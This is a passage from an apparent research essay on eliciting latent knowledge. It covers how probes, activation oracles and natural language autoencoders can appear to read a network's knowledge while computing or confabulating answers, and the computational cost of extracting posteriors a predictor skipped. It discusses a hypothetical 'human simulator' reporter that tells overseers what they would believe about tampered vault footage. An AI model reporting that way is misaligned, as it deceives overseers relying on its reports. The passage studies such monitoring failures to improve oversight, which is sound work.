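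The baseline is also the weakest part of the test in practice. Researchers can rarely prove that no better method exists, so they set C(question | input) to the value for the best method anyone has tried. If they put little effort into answering without the activations, the network will seem to contribute more than it does.

A measure of the probe's computation has to include its size as well as its running time, since a lookup table is fast but may hold the answers itself. It also has to cover a range of inputs, because for one fixed input, a program that prints "yes" takes almost no computation and may well be right. The choice of range can matter a lot. Aaronson gives the example of asking whether 432,150 is composite (divisible by something other than itself and 1). People find this question very hard for large numbers in general, but can answer it at a glance for large numbers ending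 in 0. Similarly, a probe tested only on thefts that leave the vault door open may appear to read what happened to the diamond very easily.

### Is there a boundary without a budget?

Every measure that separates reading from computing needs a limit on the reader. Counting reads doesn't make that limit less arbitrary, because the count depends on the encoding. Wu (2026), in *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources*, gives a small example in which a system stores two bits, x₁ and x₂, as x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₂, where ⊕ gives 1 if the bits differ. This keeps all the information, but finding x₁ takes two reads instead of one.

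Extending this to all eight switches gives a predictor that stores running parities: the first switch, the parity of the first two, the parity of the first three, and so on. The eighth number is the state of the light, so that answer is now localized. But to find the position of any switch after the first, a reader has to compare two numbers. Storing every parity would avoid this, but it quickly becomes impractical. Eight switches have 255 parities, one for each non-empty subset, and a hundred switches have about 10³⁰. A predictor with limited memory therefore has to leave most of these answers for the reader to work out.

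Polynomial time is a more promising candidate, because it doesn't depend on the details of the computer. *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, by Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), builds on a related idea from cryptography. A good pseudorandom generator turns a short secret seed into a long string, and cryptographers believe that no polynomial-time reader without the seed can distinguish the string from a truly random one. Finzi and colleagues define a measure of the structure that a reader with limited computation can learn from data, and treat what that reader can't predict as random. The corridor light would look random to a reader too weak to compute parity, but a slightly stronger reader would see a simple rule.

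For encrypted messages, the boundary hardly depends on the exact budget, because no realistic reader has enough compute to decrypt them. But polynomial time describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, and a particular predictor has a fixed size. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take around 10⁶⁰ steps, which technically counts as polynomial because it is a constant, though no one could carry it out. Most questions about a vault fall between the light and the cipher in difficulty, so their result depends on the budget.

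Whether a probe read an answer or computed it seems to depend on the probe's budget. But how much usable information the activations contain at each budget, and whether they reduce the computation needed at all, are still facts about the activations. A researcher can report the whole curve of usable information against budget instead of one point on it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade the complexity of a map against its accuracy, and that looks right in general. ELK does provide some budgets, though, since a reporter has to run in about the time the predictor takes, and its computation is compared with a human simulator's during training.

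The invented figures used earlier for the speed penalty show how much this second comparison matters. The predictor uses 10¹¹ operations, translating takes 10⁸, and simulating a human takes 10⁹. A probe limited to 3 × 10⁸ operations can translate but can't simulate, so on the training questions the activations give it usable information that the predicted video doesn't. Above 10⁹ operations, that extra information falls to zero because the probe can answer those questions by simulating a human.

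If the predictor uses 10¹³ operations, translating takes 10¹⁰. Any probe with enough compute to translate also has enough to simulate, so (leaving partial shortcuts aside) the test shows no contribution from the activations at any compute limit. Yet on doctored footage, the activations may be the only way to get the right answer. The test would miss this because researchers can run it only on questions whose answers they already know.

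## Experiments on probes and language-model readers that do the work themselves

Researchers rarely know how much computation a probe saves, so they run controls. They remove something the probe is meant to read, such as the effects of the network's training, and see whether the probe still succeeds. If it does, the probe is probably supplying the answer itself.

### Untrained networks and random labels

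*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) used an early control, which was to probe sentence encoders with random weights. Such a network has learned no grammar, but its activations still depend on the words it receives. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer (the design behind most language models) with random weights almost surely gives different activations for different inputs. A probe can therefore identify the words from the activations and learn from its own training which ones are nouns. To see what the network's training contributed, one has to compare the probe's accuracy on the trained and untrained networks.

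Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and changed the labels. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and relabeled the dataset to match. If "walk" happens to get "adjective", it counts as an adjective in every sentence. No network could have learned this pairing in advance, so a probe that predicts it must have memorized it. They call this a control task, and use it to define a probe's selectivity:

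selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In identifying parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes and about as accurate. Multilayer probes did better at the harder task of finding which words in a sentence depend on which. Hewitt and Liang could make multilayer probes more selective with a small loss of accuracy. Dropout (switching off random units during training), the most popular way to restrain probes, often failed to make them more selective. Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on more than their materials. Earlier researchers had compared them to thermometers.

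Low selectivity doesn't prove that the network lacks the property, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as inconclusive. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) was a prompted language model that got 74.48 percent of random tags right, only 19.80 points less than on real parts of speech. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels is due entirely to the probe. Activations that identify each word clearly make any rule from words to tags easier to learn, including a random one.

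Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them to test for particular shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when researchers patch them in elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. As a control, the researchers shuffle the labels among states at the same position and train a second probe on them. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore doesn't fully explain the probes' performance, but other, untested shortcuts still could.

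### Removing what the probe found

A probe can also read something real that the network never uses. Elazar and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with amnesic probing, which removes a property from the activations and checks whether the network's output changes. If a linear probe finds the property along a direction w, a researcher can subtract the part of the activations a that lies along it:

a′ = a − [(w · a) / (w · w)] w

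The researcher then trains a new probe on what is left, removes the direction it finds, and repeats this until no linear probe can predict the property. If the network's predictions stay the same, it probably wasn't using the property in a linearly readable form.

Ravichander and colleagues tested probes by planting features that were irrelevant to the task a network had to learn. If a probe can find such a feature, the probe's accuracy can't be evidence that the network needs the information.

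Removal is a useful check for ELK because ARC's criteria for knowledge depend on whether the predictor uses the fact. But either result can mislead. The output may change because other information shared the deleted directions, or stay the same because the network also encodes the property in a nonlinear form that the procedure doesn't remove.

### How a flexible map passes a causal test

Sutter and colleagues use a more precise causal test for whether a network runs a particular algorithm. In one example sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the network has to name the recipient, Juana. The algorithm they consider has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other person.

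The researchers first run the network on this sentence and on another in which the first person named is the giver. An invertible map converts the activations in one layer into new variables, some of which stand for the algorithm's variable. The researchers copy those from the second run into the first, convert everything back into activations and let the network finish. If the network runs the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output.

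Researchers learn the map by training it until the swaps give the outputs the algorithm predicts. A flexible map can achieve this by doing the computation itself. It can recover the names from the activations, compute which name the algorithm would give after the swap, and produce activations that make the remaining layers output that name. This requires little of the network, mainly that different inputs give different activations and that some set of activations leads to each output. Both are among the assumptions Sutter and colleagues use to prove that any algorithm can be matched to any network.

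Their experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice. They used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the mango task, and the 410-million-parameter model began to succeed about 3,000 steps into training. A map with eight layers reached nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training began. Flexible maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learned the task, but the alignment was worse after training than before. On a simpler task, checking whether vectors were equal, the most flexible map scored above 80 percent with a small random network.

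Linear maps were more informative. Their accuracy roughly followed the model's own and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But it was sometimes higher than the model's, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that a linear map can also link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. With a somewhat more expressive map, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

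A causal test with a simple edit chosen in advance can still rule out information that the later layers ignore. But once researchers train the edit to produce the outputs they expect, the map can compute the information itself, as they had worried the probe was doing. Testing on new inputs exposes some of these cases. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names, and it failed on another. A map that had captured how the network represents the giver should have worked on the new names.

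### A reader that already knows the answer

A linear probe on 4,000 activations has about 4,000 weights, and the only facts in them come from its training examples. A language model with 8 billion parameters can also read activations, but it already contains a great deal of knowledge about the world. Like a smaller probe, it can memorize labels or do part of the computation. It can also recognize the subject of a question and answer from its own memory. Random-label controls are designed to detect memorized labels, and don't reveal answers that come from the language model's prior knowledge.

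*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of using a language model to read activations. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an ordinary language model, which is given a suitable prompt but no further training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the reader on questions and answers about activations. The test questions covered six kinds of fact, such as which currency a country uses. As a control, a copy of the reader without LIT training received the original text and the question, but no activations.

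| Network and reader | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The numbers are the average share of correct answers. Neither method did better on average than a model given only the text, so these questions can't show whether a reader gets any more information from the activations.

A second experiment tested whether a reader could be recovering the input text from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama along with the question. This method also scored 0.64, averaged over the six kinds of fact. Later researchers call this shortcut text inversion. It closely resembles what a human simulator does with the predicted video.

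To separate the reader's knowledge from the network's, Li and colleagues invented people and trained the network on their biographies. In the first version, each person's attributes fitted common associations with their name. In the second they shuffled the attributes, and in the third they made up both the names and the attributes. LIT identified the country of origin 72 percent of the time in the first version, 3 percent in the second and never in the third. When the readers received activations from the network that had learned the shuffled facts, their answers matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the shuffled ones.

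The last experiment reversed the situation: the reader had learned the made-up facts and the network hadn't. A reader that reported only what the network had learned would have scored zero. Averaged over six attributes, LIT scored 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37. When the network had learned the facts too, the averages were 0.24 and 0.35. The comparison is rough, but the network's knowledge made no visible difference.

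Lucky guesses explain part of those scores, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes is scored as correct if any of its many outputs contains the answer. A logistic probe on the activations of the network that had learned the facts averaged only 0.25, so those facts may have been hard for any reader to find. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that a reader can answer from its own knowledge, but weaker evidence that it can't read the network's knowledge.

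### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language-model readers on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle receives a question with placeholder symbols in it, and the researchers add one of the network's activation vectors at each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation vector at the placeholder, v is the vector it reads, and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. The formula scales v to the length of h, so vectors from different sources have the same strength. Training used about a million examples, in which the oracle answered questions about an assistant's instructions, classified texts, or predicted the words before or after those whose activations it received.

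Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on activations from an ordinary model, then applied it to copies that had been trained further on new facts, so the oracle's weights couldn't contain those facts. On people with shuffled attributes, oracles for three open models got about 14 percent right when the prompt contained only the person's name, compared with 5 percent for readers without the oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35 percent. In another test, models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading activations.

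So at least some of the answers came from the activations. How far this applies to other models is less clear, because narrow extra training can leave an unusually readable trace. Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit this by mixing in ordinary conversations, which made up 90 percent of the training data for the secret-word models.

On ordinary reasoning, the results were much worse. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave a model pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. In one pair, the complete problem gives a swimming pool's length and width, while the incomplete one gives only its floor area. They found 54 phrases in the model's reasoning that could occur in either case, such as "That means we only need to". They forced the model to produce the same phrase while working on the incomplete problem, and asked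 the oracle whether the model lacked information.

The oracle reported missing information for 59 percent of the phrases when the problem was complete and 57 percent when it wasn't. Its answer was the same in 53 of the 54 pairs, although the model's internal state differed. Neutral phrases may carry little trace of the missing fact, in which case even a very good reader would struggle. But an oracle that so often reports missing information when nothing is missing isn't basing those reports on the model's state.

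Other controls gave similar results. Jakkli and colleagues changed the mistake in a model's earlier reasoning but kept the words the oracle read the same. The oracle's explanation changed correctly in 8 of 15 cases, and in all 8 it repeated a word from just before the ones it was reading. They also asked the oracle which number the model was about to give for various arithmetic problems. It kept answering "10" or "12", even when the correct answer was 138 or −8,369. Finally, they asked an oracle built from Qwen, a Chinese language model, about topics that Qwen censors. It revealed more without activations than with them, presumably because its training had weakened the censorship and it had already learned the facts.

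The oracle did pass one test. Jakkli and colleagues added a "pirate" direction to a model's activations that was too weak to change its text much. The oracle detected the shift, but a language model reading the output did not. Oracles can therefore pick up more than nearby words, at least when someone has pushed the activations in a single direction.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that some of the poor results come from how people test oracles. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question, so their answers hide information that is still present in the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No". On one test for sycophancy, the original oracle had 50 percent accuracy but an AUROC of 0.83. This may not explain the earlier findings, because Jakkli and colleagues had already reported AUROCs of about 0.55 to 0.60.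 It could explain them if those AUROCs were calculated from the answers alone instead of the probabilities.

Bauer and colleagues also found that oracles need more activations than some tests provide. When asked why a model was about to change course, an oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. The second score was higher than the same language model's score when it answered from the full text, which is the right comparison for ruling out text inversion.

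To discourage text inversion during training, they had another language model split a piece of reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but possible to answer from its activations. Replacing the old questions with these raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.435.

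Instructing a model to write such questions is a weaker safeguard than checking them. When Jakkli and colleagues discarded every case that a language model could answer from the preceding text, the oracle's specific and correct explanations fell from about 230 to 100, out of 2,300. Oracles are more powerful than simple linear probes, but on several narrow tasks Bauer and colleagues couldn't train an oracle to beat one.

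The control that Karvonen and colleagues used also requires a model from before the new facts or habits appeared. A LessWrong post on training oracles without a safe base model describes two oracles built from models that already had an unusual habit. The oracles rarely identified it. This is a problem for real audits because some habits appear during a model's initial training, so no clean earlier version exists.

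### Explanations that can be turned back into activations

Natural language autoencoders use a different check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector into a short text, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation vector. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction. They report the result as

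variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

A system that always guesses the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their systems score about 0.3 to 0.4 after learning to imitate summaries of the text that led to each activation, and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

This needs no labels for what the activations mean, and a text unrelated to the activation will usually produce a poor reconstruction. But a text can help the reconstructor and still contain false claims. For example, an explanation for a passage about a royal dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn about such errors and point out that the training objective doesn't require the text's meaning to relate to the activation.

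*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows that the reconstruction check reveals little about individual claims. The true account of an activation scored higher than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored higher than a fluent account of the same activation with one, two or four false claims only 56 to 64 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. A false detail can improve reconstruction as much as a true one if it helps distinguish the activation from others.

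More training doesn't fix this. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that explanations became better at predicting a model's behavior with training, but also gained unsupported details. Chen's alternative replaces the reconstructor, which makes a single guess, with a model of all the activations that could fit the explanation. The verbalizer still describes one activation, and training rewards it when that model makes the real activation likely. This slowed the growth of unsupported details while keeping the benefits. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that all their evaluation results improved early in training, but long training could make some auditing results worse.

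The reconstructor makes a causal test possible. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The explanation of its activations at the end of that line suggests that it plans to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to mention a mouse instead, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. At sufficient strength, this changed the ending as intended about half the time.

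That is good evidence that the reconstructor can write "mouse" into the model, but weaker evidence that the verbalizer read "rabbit" from it. An edit that puts the idea of a mouse into the activations might produce a line about a mouse whatever the original plan was. One check is to start with a deliberately false explanation, such as that the model plans to rhyme with "habit", and make the same change to "mouse". If this works equally well, the success of the first edit doesn't support the original explanation.

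### A control that changes only the activations

Each of these readers can get an answer from the text, from the wording of the question, or from its own knowledge. To rule out all three, a control has to keep them fixed while the correct answer changes. As a step toward this, Li and colleagues suggest finding inputs that the network and the reader answer differently, then checking whether the reader's answer changes when it receives the network's activations.

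A stricter version would use two copies of the same network. Researchers could invent a person, flip a coin, and train one copy to believe that the person's favorite food is pizza and the other that it's sushi. Both copies would receive the same prompt, which gives only the person's name, and the same reader would answer a question about each with those two options. A reader that ignores the activations gives the same answer for both copies, so it is right exactly once. If it reads both answers correctly for a share q of the pairs and ignores the activations for the rest, then

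accuracy = q + (1 − q) / 2

and so q = 2 × accuracy − 1. An accuracy of 57 percent would mean that the reader used the activations for only 14 percent of the pairs.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a check of this kind on a set of models, each trained with its own secret word. The check counted how often the reader named each word for each model. The reader rarely named a wrong word, but one exception was "book". For one network, it came up in 40 percent of the descriptions of copies trained with other secret words. Without the comparison, the reader would have seemed unusually good at detecting "book".

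A negative result would be hard to interpret without a second probe on the same activations to confirm that the fact is readable there. The test should also use people who didn't appear in the reader's training, since new names exposed the flexible maps.

Hiding the question from the model that reads an activation has limited benefit. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), one model reconstructs the input text from an activation without seeing the question, and a second model answers from that text. The first model can't tailor its output to the question, but the second can still draw on its own knowledge, and the first has learned to reconstruct text from activations.

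Even a perfect score with the two copies would show only that the answer depends on the activations. A network might hold two facts that together imply the answer, and a powerful reader could combine them. To find out whether the network had already combined them, researchers could give the same reader those two facts as a baseline, as with the switch positions in the corridor light example. A causal test with a simple edit chosen in advance could then show whether the network uses the combined result.

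In the SmartVault, the equivalent would be two plans that look the same to people and produce the same predicted video, but only one leads to a theft. A human simulator gives the same answer for both. A reader that gives different answers must be using information in the predictor's activations beyond what people can see in the plans and video, but someone has to know which plan loses the diamond to check whether those answers are correct. Researchers could know this in a simulated vault, where they control the theft. In a real vault, they would have to trust that the reader behaves as it did in the simulation.

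## How hard it is to extract an answer the predictor skipped

A predictor can forecast a video as accurately as anyone could without ever computing whether the diamond is in the vault. An honest reporter then has to finish the inference itself, which can take anything from a single division to more computation than all the world's computers could complete in the age of the universe.

### A forecast that leaves out the posterior

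Suppose the diamond is in the vault with probability 0.9, someone tampers with the camera with probability 0.1, and neither event affects the other. The video shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has tampered. An empty pedestal appears only if nobody has tampered (0.9) and the diamond is gone (0.1), so the probability that the video shows a diamond is

1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91

No forecast can do better, and this one took one multiplication and one subtraction. The owner instead wants to know how likely the diamond is to be there, given that the video shows one. That probability is 0.9 / 0.91, or about 0.989. As with the thief's fate in the earlier example, the forecast doesn't need that number, so the predictor can skip it.

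If the predictor also had to forecast what a guard will find the next morning, it would need the 0.989, because that is the probability that the guard finds the diamond given that the video showed one.

In this example a reporter could do the missing division itself, but a net with thousands of variables has far too many possible worlds to add up one by one.

### Running the prediction backwards

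A general method recovers all the skipped posteriors at once, provided the predictor makes its forecast by explicit sums and products. Darwiche (2003), in *A differential approach to inference in Bayesian networks*, writes the whole net as one polynomial with a term for each possible world. Each term is the product of the relevant probabilities from the net's tables and a switch for each variable's value in that world. A switch is 1 if the value agrees with the observations and 0 otherwise, so the polynomial adds up the probabilities of the worlds that remain possible.

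Once the video shows a diamond, the polynomial for the vault is

F = 0.9d × (0.1t + 0.9u) + 0.1g × 0.1t

Here d and g are the switches for "diamond present" and "diamond gone", and t and u are those for "tampered" and "untampered". Nobody has observed any of these directly, so all four are 1, and F is 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91.

Every world contains either d or g and never both. The derivative of F with respect to d is therefore the total probability of the worlds in which the diamond is present and the video shows one. Dividing by F gives the posterior:

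P(diamond | video) = (∂F/∂d) / F = 0.9 / 0.91

A computer can get all the derivatives by evaluating F from the switches up to the total, then working back down in one sweep, starting with a derivative of 1 at the total. An addition passes its derivative unchanged to each of its inputs. A multiplication passes each input its own derivative times the product of the other inputs. If a switch feeds several operations, the contributions add up. The switch t, for example, gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 from the first half of the formula and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 from the second.

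| Value | Derivative | Probability given the video |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond present | 0.90 | 0.989 |
| Diamond gone | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Tampered | 0.10 | 0.110 |
| Untampered | 0.81 | 0.890 |

The forward pass sends one number along each connection of the calculation and the backward pass sends one more, so computing all the posteriors takes a small constant multiple of the operations needed for the forecast. Darwiche points out that simpler exact methods have to start again for every variable.

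*A Differential Semantics for Jointree Algorithms*, by Park and Darwiche, shows that the mainstream inference algorithms of the time were already doing this, though no one had described them that way. These algorithms pass messages inwards to the root of a tree, which evaluates the polynomial, and then outwards again, which differentiates it. The procedure resembles back-propagation, which computes the gradients for gradient descent, so anyone who can train a neural network already has most of the software.

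### The price, and the shortcuts that break it

This limits the computation that honest answers require for one type of predictor, but the limit is high. The backward pass redoes the inference in about as many operations as the forecast, so if the forecast takes 10¹³ operations, computing the posteriors takes roughly another 10¹³. A developer might accept two or three times as much computation. But in the invented figures used earlier for a predictor of this size, the translator needed 10¹⁰ operations and the human simulator 10⁹, so a speed penalty would never select a reporter that ran the whole backward pass. Asking more questions about each video wouldn't change this, because one run of human inference, like one backward pass, can serve for all of them.

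The method also returns posteriors for the predictor's own variables one at a time, and a human concept may depend on several of them together. Suppose the thief and the guard are each at the east exit with probability 0.5 and at the west exit otherwise. Those probabilities are consistent with the guard always catching the thief and with the guard never doing so. Second derivatives would settle this case because they cover every pair of variables, but a net with a million variables has about 500 billion pairs, and some concepts involve far more than two variables. Someone could instead add a variable for the concept to the net before the forward pass, but they would first have to define it in the predictor's terms, which is the translation problem again.

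The most serious condition is that the calculation must still contain the full model. Darwiche contrasts his polynomial with earlier ones that had no switches because their users had fixed the observations in advance. The earlier polynomials gave correct probabilities for those observations but couldn't be used for any others.

A trained network has no particular reason to keep the switches. In the formula for F, the bracket 0.1t + 0.9u always equals 1 during forecasting, so a predictor could save work by dropping it:

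F = 0.9d + 0.1g × 0.1t

The forecast is still 0.91, and the derivative for d still gives the right answer about the diamond. But the derivative for t is now 0.01 instead of 0.10, so the backward pass gives a 1.1 percent probability of tampering instead of the correct 11 percent. Someone who knew where both tampering switches were could notice that their probabilities no longer add up to one, but a reporter that read only t could not detect the error.

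*On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (2017) lists determinism, decomposability and smoothness as properties that Darwiche's original method assumed. The shortcut breaks smoothness, which requires the two sides of an addition to contain the same variables. Gradient descent doesn't enforce any of these properties.

The calculation 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 has no switches at all, but a reporter that can identify which number belongs to which event can still recover the posterior by Bayes' rule. It reruns the forecast with the diamond's probability set to 1, which gives the chance of this video when the diamond is present. It then multiplies that chance by 0.9 and divides by 0.91. This takes one extra forecast per question.

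But suppose the predictor has stored only the product, 0.09. The product is the same if tampering has probability 0.9 and the diamond is present with probability 0.1. In that world, the probability that the diamond is there given the video is 0.1 / 0.91, or 11 percent. The two worlds lead to the same forecasts but opposite advice for the owner, and no computation on the product can determine which one the vault is in.

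### Three hardness results and what they assume

Even if extracting an answer takes only a constant multiple of the forecast's computation, it is impractical when the forecast itself takes too much. The calculation in Darwiche's construction grows in proportion to the number of variables but exponentially with the net's width, which measures how many variables the calculation has to handle together. At a width of 60, with yes-or-no variables, the exponential factor is 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸.

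Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that this kind of inference is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a very large class of puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The proof encodes a complicated logical formula in a net. For example, the net could describe 100 switches, each equally likely to be up or down, and a lamp that lights if and only if the switches satisfy the formula. The probability that the lamp lights is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution, so computing that probability would reveal whether there is one.

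This assumes that the net can have any structure and that the answer must be exact. If the formula has a single solution, the lamp lights with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and only an extremely precise calculation could tell that from zero. Someone who wants a forecast to the nearest percentage point or so can set the switches at random 10,000 times and count how often the lamp lights.

Cooper's result also applies to the forecast itself, since a predictor would output the lamp's probability, so it doesn't show that posteriors are harder to get than predictions. The backward pass shows that they aren't when the predictor does exact inference in Darwiche's form. They become harder when the predictor avoids exact inference, for example by generating possible videos at random instead of computing their probabilities. Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that, under plausible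 assumptions, some distributions are easy to sample from although nobody can compute their probabilities efficiently.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby (1993) proved in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* that estimating a conditional probability to within any fixed error below one half is NP-hard in general. Always answering 50 percent gives an error of at most one half.

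For example, suppose the vault has an alarm, and the probability that there is a robber is one half. If there is a robber, the alarm sounds when the 100 switches solve the puzzle. If there isn't, it sounds only when all 100 switches are up and 20 coins also land heads. Once the alarm has sounded, there can't be a robber if the puzzle has no solution, but if it has at least one, a robber is more than a million times as likely as no robber. So anyone who could estimate the probability of a robber, even roughly, would know whether the puzzle has a solution.

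If the puzzle has few solutions or none, the predictor can skip it and forecast that this alarm won't sound, which is almost always right. A reporter can't skip the puzzle once the alarm has sounded. But the example relies on an observation that almost never happens by chance, and on probabilities extremely close to zero. In 1997 Dagum and Luby gave a fast approximation method for nets whose tables contain no such extreme probabilities.

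In *On the hardness of approximate reasoning*, Dan Roth (1996) showed that computing probabilities can be hard even when finding a single solution is trivial. Suppose every corridor has a camera at each end, some cameras cover several corridors, and each camera works with probability one half. Finding an arrangement in which every corridor has a working camera is easy, since all the cameras could be working. But the probability that every corridor is covered depends on the number of such arrangements, and counting them is in general at least as hard as solving the NP puzzles. Roth found that for many restricted kinds of formula, even approximating the count to within a small relative error is hard. An owner who accepts an absolute error of a percentage point could again use random trials.

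### Why the worst case may not be the usual case

Under the usual assumptions about NP, all three results rule out a fast method that works on every net. They don't establish how often a question about a vault will be hard. The difficulty in the proofs comes from nets built around logic puzzles, and a question about a robbery usually isn't such a puzzle.

Restricting the shape of the belief network doesn't by itself remove the difficulty. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994) proves that finding the single most probable explanation of some evidence remains hard for several restricted kinds of graph, and uses the same technique to strengthen Cooper's result. The difficulty also depends on the numbers in the network's tables. Park and Darwiche report that real networks with widths up to 60 compiled into calculations of only a few thousand steps because of regularities in their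 tables.

Their most extreme example is a net in which every variable is connected to every other and every probability is one half. This is the worst possible graph, and a method that uses only the graph needs exponential time. But no variable changes the odds of any other, so the polynomial factors into one short sum per variable, or a hundred short sums for a hundred variables.

Hard inference is an obstacle for the human simulator too. Christiano and colleagues think it is implausible that anyone could do exact inference in the human's net, because the real world contains exponentially difficult inference problems. This difficulty favors the translator only if the predictor has already solved the problem.

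### An encrypted message, with and without the plaintext

Ciphers are the clearest test case because good ones are hard to break for practically every key, not just in rare constructed cases. This assumption is stronger than those behind the NP-hardness results, though cryptographers rely on it daily. Christiano and colleagues mention a person who writes some text and encrypts it. Even an identical person watching would take exponentially long to work out the original text.

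Suppose a robber types a message to an accomplice, and the encrypted version will appear on a screen in view of the camera. The picture in the earlier footage shakes very slightly with each keystroke. The predictor has learned to recover the text and the encryption key from the shaking, and it runs the cipher to predict the symbols on the screen. Its activations then contain the original text, or plaintext, so a direct translator only has to look it up.

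A human simulator has the same footage, but the human model it runs can't read keystrokes from a trembling picture, so it has only the symbols on the screen to work from. With a 128-bit key, it would have to try about 1.7 × 10³⁸ keys on average, which would take around five trillion years at a billion billion keys per second.

Suppose the robber brings in a sheet of paper with the encrypted message already on it. The predictor only needs to keep drawing the same symbols on the sheet to forecast the rest of the video. Its activations never contain the plaintext, so the translator must do the same five trillion years of work as the simulator.

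In an intermediate case, the predictor might have worked out the key because forecasting a later message requires it, but never applied it to this message. The predictor then hasn't computed the answer, but only a tiny step is missing.

| What the predictor holds | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | Looks it up | Stuck |
| Encrypted message and key | Runs the cipher in reverse, perhaps 10⁴ operations | Stuck |
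| Encrypted message only | Stuck | Stuck |

The backward pass does not help with the last row. A predictor that forecast the symbols by summing over every possible text and key could get the plaintext's posterior for a constant multiple of the forecast's computation, but nobody could run that forecast even once. Copying the symbols is a shortcut that leaves out the text and key.

The question in the first row looks good for training. A trusted person could write the message and give the trainers the plaintext, so the trainers would have a correct label for a question the simulator can't answer with any feasible amount of computation. A reporter trained on many such questions would have to learn to read messages from the activations. But it might learn only that, and still simulate human beliefs about diamonds, like the mixed reporter described earlier.

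### Numbers that pass for primes

With a cipher, people at least know which fact they are missing and how to check a proposed answer. Paul Christiano's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) describes a stranger possibility, in which a predictor gives the same output for two different reasons and no one has a fast way to tell which reason applies.

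His example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, pick a random number a smaller than n, raise it to the power n, and find the remainder after dividing by n. The number passes if the remainder is a:

aⁿ ≡ a (mod n)

Computers can do this quickly even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Every prime passes, and most other numbers soon fail. For n = 15 and a = 2, the remainder is 8, so 15 isn't prime. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes by coincidence, because no prime factor appears twice and subtracting one from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

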